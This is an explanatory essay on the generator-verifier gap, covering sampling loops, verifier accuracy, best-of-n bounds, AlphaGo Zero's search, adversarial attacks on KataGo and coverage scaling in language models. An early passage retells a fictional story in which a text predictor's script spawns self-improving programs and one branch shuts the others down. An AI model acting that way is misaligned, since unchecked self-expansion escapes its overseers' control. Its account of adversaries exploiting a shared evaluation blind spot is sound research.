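# The generator-verifier gap: when running a predictor in a loop makes it more capable

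## What the claim says and how to measure what a loop adds

A language model predicts text. It takes the beginning of a document and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Drawing words from those probabilities, one after another, produces an answer to a question, a proof or a piece of code. Because each word is drawn at random, asking the same question twice usually produces two different answers, and often one is better.

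That variation is useful to anyone who can tell good answers from bad ones. A programmer can put the predictor in a loop, an ordinary program that calls it repeatedly, checks the answers and uses the results to decide what to keep or try next. The predictor is the generator, which produces candidate answers. The verifier judges them and may be a fixed rule, software tests, a proof checker, another trained model or a person. Researchers call the advantage of checking answers over producing them the generator-verifier gap, or the generation-verification gap. Some of them argue that this gap determines whether a loop makes a predictor more capable or only more expensive to run.

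### From a predictor to an optimizer

The argument for taking such loops seriously goes like this:

1. A predictor that rarely gives a good answer still gives one now and then, if somebody asks often enough.
2. A loop can ask often, and it can keep the candidates that score well against some target.
3. The answers it keeps therefore score higher than the predictor's typical answer, and the loop can use them as the starting point for another round.
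4. An optimizer is anything that reliably pushes outcomes toward a target. Predictor and loop together do that, so together they are an optimizer, even if nothing inside the predictor aims at the target.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the two parts amortised and direct optimization. Amortised optimization learns from many solved examples how to go straight from a problem to a likely solution. Direct optimization searches for a solution to the problem at hand. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas one that picks moves without searching must first be trained on millions of games. A language model on its own mostly does amortised optimization, so what it can do depends on its training data and how well it generalizes from them. A loop adds some direct search, and more computing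 time allows more of it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the argument through a fictional story. A user asks a pure text predictor for a better way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it replies with a short script. The script calls the predictor for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the darker of the story's two endings, the programs rewrite one another until they form a self-improving system, though the model itself never changes. This ending depends on a model call in one branch of programs, which rates that branch as better coordinated than the others. The branch then shuts the others down. The story assumes the rating is correct without explaining why. Without a correct rating, the programs would be running unchecked ideas, and they might do damage but would not get steadily better at anything.

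The claim under examination is therefore that selection pushes outcomes toward a target only where checking a candidate is easier than producing one. Noam Brown of OpenAI, on the podcast episode Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, placed problems on a spectrum. A Sudoku puzzle is near one end because it takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Naming the capital of Bhutan is near the other, because somebody who does not know the answer will not recognize it either, and two years of thinking would not help. People disagree about how many real tasks are near the Sudoku end. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the view that checking is easy in general, and does not share it.

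The boldest version of the claim comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds at most, many checks can run at once, the result tracks the quality of the solution with little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just passed or failed. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five within a few years.

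Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the field's popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of these meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would have trouble becoming popular. If so, the benchmarks are weak evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check, since they include hardly any. The law also concerns training, where a verdict changes the model, while a loop can use the same verdict without changing the model. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) also requires the verifier to hold up against a generator that is under pressure to fool it, a condition missing from Wei's list. According to the paper, only formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, have verifiers of this kind today.

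### Three meanings of "easier"

"Checking is easier than producing" can mean that checking takes less work or that the verifier is right more often than the generator. It can also have a more technical meaning from complexity theory. People switch between these meanings without saying so.

The most familiar comparison is between the work of checking an answer and the work of producing it. In Wei's examples, a completed crossword is trivial to check, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also points out that people can make checking quicker by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or good test cases for a coding exercise.

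A loop can still gain from a check that takes as much work as producing the answer. Bookkeepers used to add a long column of figures twice because they seldom made the same slip both times. The work each check takes determines how many candidates a loop can check with a given amount of compute.

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem takes grows with the size of the problem. Checking a full 9×9 Sudoku grid means confirming that each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once, and that the printed clues are still in place. An N×N grid has 3N such groups of N cells each, so the work of checking grows roughly as N². But for every known method of filling in the grid, the time taken on the worst puzzles eventually outgrows N², N³ and any other fixed power of N.

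The class NP contains yes-or-no questions of this sort, where a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. "Does this grid have a solution?" is in NP because the completed grid is such a proof. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would make producing a solution harder than checking one in a precise sense, but nobody has proved it.

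This theory gives only limited support to the claim, for which it is often cited, that checking is easier in general. It concerns the worst cases as problems grow without limit, whereas an ordinary computer program solves any newspaper Sudoku in an instant. It also covers only "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a solution exists, but there is no comparably short known proof that a large grid has none. The theory doesn't apply to an essay or a diet, because neither has a formal check.

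A verifier can help without being more accurate than the generator.

### What checking adds to the average answer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as a quantity that one can measure, and then used it to study models that check their own answers. Start with a generator and the average true score of its answers. Let the verifier attach a weight to each answer, and change the generator's probabilities in proportion to those weights, so that answers the verifier favours become more common. The gap is the average true score after this reweighting minus the average true score before it. In their notation, with f for the generator, g for the verifier, J for the average score and f[w] for the reweighted generator:

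gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

The simplest weight is 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest, which amounts to throwing the rejected answers away.

For a single prompt the gap has a compact form. Write u for the true score of an answer, w for its weight, and E for the average over the generator's answers. After reweighting, the average score is E[wu]/E[w]. Subtract the old average:

gain = E[wu]/E[w] − E[u] = (E[wu] − E[w]·E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

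Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a loop of this kind gains on a prompt exactly when the verifier tends to give better answers higher weights. Song and colleagues state the same condition, that a positive correlation between weight and true score guarantees a positive gap.

The formula does not compare the verifier's skill with the generator's, but it does require the generator's answers to differ. If a generator returns the same answer every time, u is constant, the covariance is zero and no verifier can help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) uses a related condition, that a model's answers vary enough in quality for some to be well above average. It proves that, under this condition, the advantage of methods with a verifier over methods without one grows with the computing budget. It also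 reports experiments on mathematics problems, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, that are consistent with this result.

Now take a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let the generator be right with probability p, and let the verifier accept right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. A wrong answer that gets through is a false positive, so b is the false positive rate. Among accepted answers, right ones turn up in proportion to p·a and wrong ones in proportion to (1 − p)·b. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

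odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calls this the verification odds law, though it is just Bayes' rule. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b. If a equals b, acceptance carries no information and leaves the odds unchanged. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) proves that a yes/no verifier improves on plain sampling if and only if its accuracies on good and bad candidates add up to more than 1. Those accuracies are a and 1 − b, so the condition is a > b, which is the same threshold.

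Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The verifier judges 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78% of answers correctly, so it errs more than twice as often as the generator. But a/b is 2, so the odds of a right answer double from 9:1 to 18:1. Accepted answers are right 94.7% of the time, so the loop nearly halves the error rate. The verifier accepts 76% of all answers, so the loop needs about 1.3 draws on average per accepted answer.

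A verifier that accepts everything makes the correct call 90% of the time with this generator. That is better than 78%, but the verifier is useless because it gives the same verdict on right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure. A verifier doesn't need to know more than the generator, but its verdicts must carry some information about which of the generator's answers are wrong.

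By the same arithmetic, most accepted answers can still be wrong when right answers are rare, which is when people most want a loop to help. Suppose the generator is right once in 100 attempts and has a much better verifier, which accepts 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right rise ninefold, from 1:99 to 9:99, so accepted answers are right about 8% of the time. For an accepted answer to be as likely right as wrong, a/b would have to reach 99. With a at 0.9, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in 100 wrong answers.

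### Coverage and selection

Drawing more answers does not fix this. When a loop makes many attempts, two quantities matter, coverage and selection. Coverage, often written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single question and independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the generator above reaches 63% at 100 attempts and 95% at 300. Selection is picking a correct answer from among the attempts. For a given k, coverage depends only on the generator, but how often the user receives one of the correct answers it produces depends on the verifier.

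*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses the success rate of a loop with a single generator and a yes/no verifier as the product of two factors: the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. More attempts raise only the first factor. In the example, the verifier accepts about 11% of candidates, so after 20 attempts it has very probably accepted one, and success stays near 8% however long the loop runs. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, keeps rising toward 100%. At 100 attempts, the candidates include a correct answer 63% of the time, but the loop returns one only 8% of the time.

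*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for that shortfall, coverage minus the success rate after selection. A large gap in this sense is bad because correct answers are generated but not selected, whereas a large gap in Song and colleagues' sense is good because it means that checking helps. An oracle verifier, which never accepts a wrong candidate, brings the shortfall to zero if it also recognizes a right answer when there is one. Below, "gap" has its broader meaning, the advantage of checking over producing.

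One remedy for a weak verifier is to check more than once. If the errors of several checks are independent, each check multiplies the odds by its own a/b. Three independent checks of the kind just described would raise the odds from 1:99 to 729:99, and accepted answers would be right 88% of the time. Aksu proves the general result that the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired reliability.

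Independence is a strong assumption, however. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) considers repeated checks by one verifier, or by several with the same blind spots, where some wrong answers pass every time. If 5% of the generator's errors are of that kind, no number of repetitions can bring b below 0.05. The odds that an accepted answer is right can then rise at most twentyfold, so from a start of 1:99, at most about 17% of accepted answers are right.

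This is also why a and b depend on the generator and the problems as well as the verifier. According to the same paper, the false positive rate should be measured on the generator's own mistakes, since a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching the ones a particular generator tends to make. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o as verifiers on 12 benchmarks. It found that weak generators' errors are easier to detect, and that verifiers recognize correct answers more reliably on easy problems. So a better generator may well need a better verifier to keep the same a/b.

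The dependence on difficulty can also make results pooled across questions misleading. Suppose a verifier accepts most answers to easy questions and few answers to hard ones, regardless of what the answer is. Right answers are more common on easy questions, so in the pooled data the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and looks informative. But within each question the covariance is zero, so a loop that picks among several answers to one question would gain nothing from the verifier.

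### How far selection can push, in bits

Percentages depend on the task, so to compare the strength of selection across tasks, it helps to measure how far the loop moves the distribution of answers from the predictor's own. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. Making an answer certain takes one bit if its original probability was one half, and about 20 bits if it was one in a million.

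The most common form of selection is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Suppose no two candidates have the same score, and rank every possible answer from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The best of n draws has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's distribution gives

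log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats. Ten draws buy about 2 bits, a hundred buy 5.2, a thousand buy 8.5 and a million buy 18.5. After the first few, each tenfold increase in cost adds a little over 3 bits.

For years papers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n picks the good one almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. The formula comes close to the true divergence when every output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never repeat, which is often the case with long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*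 (2024) derives the same bound in another way and adds bounds for other measures of divergence.

So a thousand samples can shift the distribution substantially, but by at most about 8.5 bits. An answer that the predictor gives once in a million draws will appear in about one in a thousand runs of a thousand samples. In the other runs, even a perfect verifier cannot choose that answer, because it was never sampled.

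The bits also measure only how far the loop moves the distribution. An inaccurate verifier can move it just as far as an accurate one, but in a less useful direction. In a simulation, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* fixed the correlation between the verifier's score and the true score, and found that the gain from best-of-n shrinks in proportion to that correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the loop got 50.2% of the gain a perfect verifier would have given. Assuming a fixed correlation is optimistic, because a real verifier's scores may track quality well among ordinary answers but badly among the extreme ones that a large n produces.

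For verifier's law, the bound means that an easy check makes a loop strong only if the predictor already gets fairly near the answer. Trying a 128-bit encryption key, for example, takes a tiny fraction of a second and the verdict is practically never wrong, so checking a key is far easier than finding one. But a predictor with no information about the key is 128 bits away from it, and a billion draws make up fewer than 30 of those bits. Wei's law allows for such cases by applying only to tasks that are "possible to solve", and it depends heavily on that condition.

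A loop can also exceed the limit of log n − (n − 1)/n by working in stages, because that limit applies to one round of selection and rounds add up. Suppose a loop builds an answer in ten steps and keeps the best of ten candidates at each. This takes about as much computation as generating ten complete answers and choosing the best, but it raises the limit from 2 bits to 20. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this kind of block-by-block selection and report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. It requires a verifier that can tell a promising fragment from a hopeless one. A combination lock that clicked at every correct digit would be easy to open, and Wei's fifth condition, that solutions can be ranked, describes similar feedback. There is no such feedback when guessing the encryption key, because a key with 127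 correct bits fails just as completely as a random one.

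## Board games: look-ahead search around a move predictor

In Go, the rules determine who won only when the game is over, and the move that decided it may have come a hundred moves earlier. Yet AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, became far stronger than any human by running a move predictor in a loop. It started from random play, with no human games to learn from and only the rules to check its moves against.

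### The loop inside AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes in the board and its recent history. It outputs a list p, with a probability for each possible move, and a number v, which estimates how likely the player to move is to win. The list p serves as the generator and v as a fallible verifier.

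To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root and each branch is a move. One round of the search, a simulation, goes like this:

1. From the root, the program follows the most promising move at each position until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network once on that position, which gives move probabilities there and an estimate v of who is winning.
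3. It passes v back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its value Q becomes the average of all the estimates made below it.

The most promising move a in position s is the one with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits, the sum runs over all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

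Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.56. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.60, so it scores 0.60 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.70. The next simulation goes to B. If B's average value stays near 0.60, B will get most of the later visits, even though the network initially gave it a tenth of A's probability.

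In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π, by the rule

π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

With τ at 1, a move's probability is proportional to its visits. As τ falls toward 0, the most visited move's probability approaches 1. The program used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the positions, and a τ close to 0 after that. It also mixed 25% random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, so that the search might try moves to which the network gave very low probability.

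Training pulls the network toward what the search found. The program plays against itself and stores, for every position, the search's probabilities π and the eventual winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves v toward the actual result, and the second moves p toward π. The search in the next batch of games then starts from better guesses and uses better evaluations, so it finds better moves again, and the network learns those. Teaching a network to give at once what a slow loop worked out is distillation, which developers now also use on language models.

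As a further check, the program used a new network to generate training games only if that network had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues trained their largest version for 40 days on 29 million games. They entered the network in a tournament twice, once with 5 seconds of search per move and once alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. The network reached 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

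*Truth From Zero* (2017) puts the higher figure more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The lower one is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, a difference of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. This estimate is extrapolated through opponents of intermediate strength, but the gain is very large even if the estimate is imprecise.

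The search loop had also shaped the network that played alone, because it supplied the training targets. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train from scratch, and the network trained on search ended up a much stronger player.

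*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and kept training one network. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. A loop with a better generator needs to look at fewer candidates, and AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

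Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give a finer breakdown. They took AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero apart and entered the parts in one tournament, with these Elo ratings:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimate only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

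A player that has only the value estimate must choose a move by comparing the positions its legal moves lead to, which amounts to best-of-n with every legal move as a candidate. In both programs this beat picking the most probable move, by 215 points in one and 126 in the other, so these networks were better at judging a position than at picking a move directly. It also takes one network call per legal move, or around 30 in a typical position, while picking the most probable move takes only one. Looking further ahead added another 440 to 480 points.

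### Moving the search into the weights

If training teaches a network what search would have found, more training should make some of the search unnecessary. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of extra training replaces in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, sizes at which an existing program can play perfectly, and then tested models on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

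Each tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search compute, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, cutting a 64-position search down to one position takes roughly 34 times as much training. Jones was surprised that the two were so interchangeable, having expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Since training is done once and search is repeated at every move, the choice that uses less total compute depends on how many games the program will play.

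Search could replace training only up to a point, though. For each fixed network, strength rose along an S-shaped curve as the search tree grew, so enlarging an already large tree hardly helped.

Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. A toy model that Christiano pointed out gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. This is best-of-n with a perfect verifier, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two budgets. The model gives 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, whereas Jones measured about 500. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence, and later evidence suggests that it is. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grows with compute at similar rates in Connect Four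 and Pentago, but at a different rate in Jones's Hex data.

Ruoss and colleagues tried to build a chess player that uses no look-ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, about 24 years of work for a single processor. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. In play, the network rates each legal move without considering any reply and picks the highest-rated one. Memorization cannot explain its strength, since nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

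This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. In the researchers' tournament, it finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. The network had therefore learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search had found.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network, as playing at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The paper's test games only weakly support this, because BT4 won all five against a human rated above 2,100, and grandmasters are rated several hundred points higher. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale that is not comparable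 with Lichess's.

Searchless chess is consistent with the idea that the loop provides the capability, because the networks were trained on the results of earlier search. The data for Ruoss and colleagues' network came from an engine that searches, and Leela's networks learned from games played with search.

### What is easy to check in Go

Checking a Go move is not easy in the complexity-theory sense. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to verify it, but proving that a Go move wins requires showing that every reply has a good answer, that every reply to that answer has another, and so on to the end of the game. The proof is a tree that grows exponentially with the length of the game, and nobody knows a short substitute that works in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) calls optimal play intractable in a game this complex,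 with roughly 10^172 possible positions.

A program can easily apply the rules, so it knows exactly which position follows from any move, and it can score a finished game without error. Silver and colleagues list both abilities among the few pieces of knowledge they gave AlphaGo Zero. Neither shows whether a particular move was good, because a player can blunder and still win. But over millions of games, the results carry information about which kinds of position tend to lead to wins, and v learns from them.

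The search then turns these rough estimates into a better judgment. Running the network many times can beat its first answer because the search applies the rules of the game to produce later positions, which give the network new information. These positions are closer to the end of the game, where it is usually clearer who is winning. If a tempting move has a strong reply, the move's value drops once the search has looked at that reply.

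So the gap that matters in Go is between a quick evaluation and a longer one. In terms of the covariance formula, the search reweights the network's move probabilities, and it helps whenever the moves that gain weight tend to be the better ones. Go supports the claim that loops need a generator-verifier gap if "easier to check" means that extra work makes a judgment more accurate. If it meant that a right answer comes with a short proof, Go would be a counterexample.

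### Does amplification need a final score?

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano describes the move probabilities of AlphaGo Zero's network (Google DeepMind, 2017) as a weak policy, meaning a quick way of choosing actions. The search amplifies that policy by calling it many times to reach better decisions, and training then teaches the policy to reach those decisions directly. As the policy improves, so does the search, which gives the policy a better target to train on.

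Christiano proposed doing the same with other ways of thinking longer. His post *Capability amplification* (2019) describes a hypothetical system that cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and works out the answer from its replies. The approach attracted him for safety reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people want, which nobody knows how to write, whereas amplification needs only a step that makes a policy more capable without corrupting its aims. He added that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not be such a step.

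Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, argued instead that AlphaGo Zero stays on course because its search ends in a precise formal criterion, winning the game. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs on a position. A second network is trained to produce directly the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, the first runs for 200 more steps from there, and the process repeats. Unless the original network would improve without limit, this process stalls, because it has no outside measure of whether the networks are playing better or worse. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the system being amplified can already become very smart in the limit.

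Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider that a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually. They disagree about whether human judgment, given enough time, can serve the same purpose as the final score in Go. AlphaGo Zero isn't evidence either way, because it always had the score. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly argued that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both sides play at random, while amplified question-answering has no such signal.

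Critics later objected to Christiano's description of the algorithm, and the account by Silver and colleagues supports them on two points. His wording suggests that DeepMind trained the network first and added the search afterwards. AlphaGo Fan worked that way, but in AlphaGo Zero the search supplied training targets from the first game. This slip matters little, because the rest of his post relies on the correct order.

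He also wrote that the amplification step includes "a rollout to see who wins", meaning a quick playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, it stops and uses the network's estimate of who will win. This affects the argument about the final score, because with rollouts every simulation would end in a real result. In AlphaGo Zero, real results enter mainly through training, and in the middle of a game the program relies on the network's estimates except in lines that reach the end.

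In *Capability amplification*, Christiano also argues that the difference between evaluating an argument and solving a problem from scratch is probably superficial, because people who can evaluate arguments can use that ability to build them together. Go partly supports this view. A program that evaluates positions well can find good moves by searching, and training then teaches it to choose those moves quickly. But AlphaGo Zero had not closed the gap by the end of its training, when its network alone was still rated 2,130 points below the network with search. Because the search relies on evaluation, errors in evaluation also lead to bad moves.

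### A blind spot that more search does not remove

KataGo learns and searches in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it. They trained adversaries solely to beat it. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule against premature passing completely stopped this attack, so they repeated the training against the protected version.

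The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. But it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at 10 million, though they played only 50 games at each of these settings. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

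KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The search averages the estimates of a single network, and if the network misjudges rings, it misjudges them at nearly every position the search visits. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones, as with repeated checks by a single verifier. More search presumably helps a little because some lines of play continue past the capture, where the damage is visible.

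The final score could have corrected the network only for positions that came up in training. In self-play both sides share the same blind spot, so neither sets the trap. But the trap is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

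KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had trained on such positions for well over a year. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The resulting network usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the network's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional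 network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack still worked. Since the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks, they consider self-play training a likely cause.

The defenses made attacks harder. The adversary that won 56% of its games faced sixteen times as much search as the one that originally won 97%, and the adversary trained after the nine rounds needed more compute when its opponent searched more. But none of the three defenses withstood a newly trained adversary, even though KataGo remained superhuman against ordinary opponents. Its evaluations were accurate enough in normal play, and the adversaries won by steering the game into positions where those evaluations were too inaccurate.

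## Drawing many answers and keeping one that passes a test

KataGo's search uses its own network to evaluate a game position by position. The simplest loop around a language model instead generates many complete answers to the same question, each in a separate attempt, and returns one that passes some test. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works with up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

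### How coverage grows

The experiments used five collections of problems. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and MATH has harder math problems. MiniF2F-MATH has problems written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. CodeContests has competitive programming problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite has real issues from software projects on GitHub, and a fix counts if the project's tests pass.

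Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a whole session of reading and editing code, so they made only 250 attempts per issue, using the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. For the other collections, they drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.

Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Very weak models also gained a lot. Between one attempt and 10,000, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

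Trying a cheap model several times can also cost less than using a better one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For the same amount of computation, the smaller Llama covered more of GSM8K and MATH than the larger one, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests.

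GSM8K and MATH have no mechanical test that would work on a new problem, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by a reward model's scores, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy of all three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. On MATH with the smaller Llama, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

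Voting stalls because an answer that comes up once in 100 attempts can't win a vote, no matter how many attempts there are. A reward model could in principle identify it. The researchers read 105 of the smaller Llama's correct GSM8K answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on most of the problems the model rarely solved. A good enough verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to recognize correct answers. But they checked a much stronger model than Pythia-160M, whose 57% may include many lucky guesses.

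*ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same shortfall on a newer task, choosing where on a screen to click. Across four models, the chance that at least one of eight samples was right was 5.1 to 11.0 points higher than the accuracy of a single best guess. But picking the click closest to all the others, a kind of majority vote for coordinates, changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the single guess was wrong but the eight samples included a right click, it often appeared only once or twice.

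### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls roughly as a fixed power of the number of attempts, k. When coverage is high, this value is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by about the same factor.

This is odd, because on a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. That chance falls exponentially with k, much faster than any power law.

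Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose the values of p in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average across problems falls only as 1/k. After 99 attempts, 1% of problems remain unsolved on average, and reaching 0.1% takes 999. The easy problems are solved early, and those left after k attempts mostly have a success rate per attempt, p, below about 1/k, so the average depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

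Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in general. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(s−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−s). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies a density of this form near p = 0.

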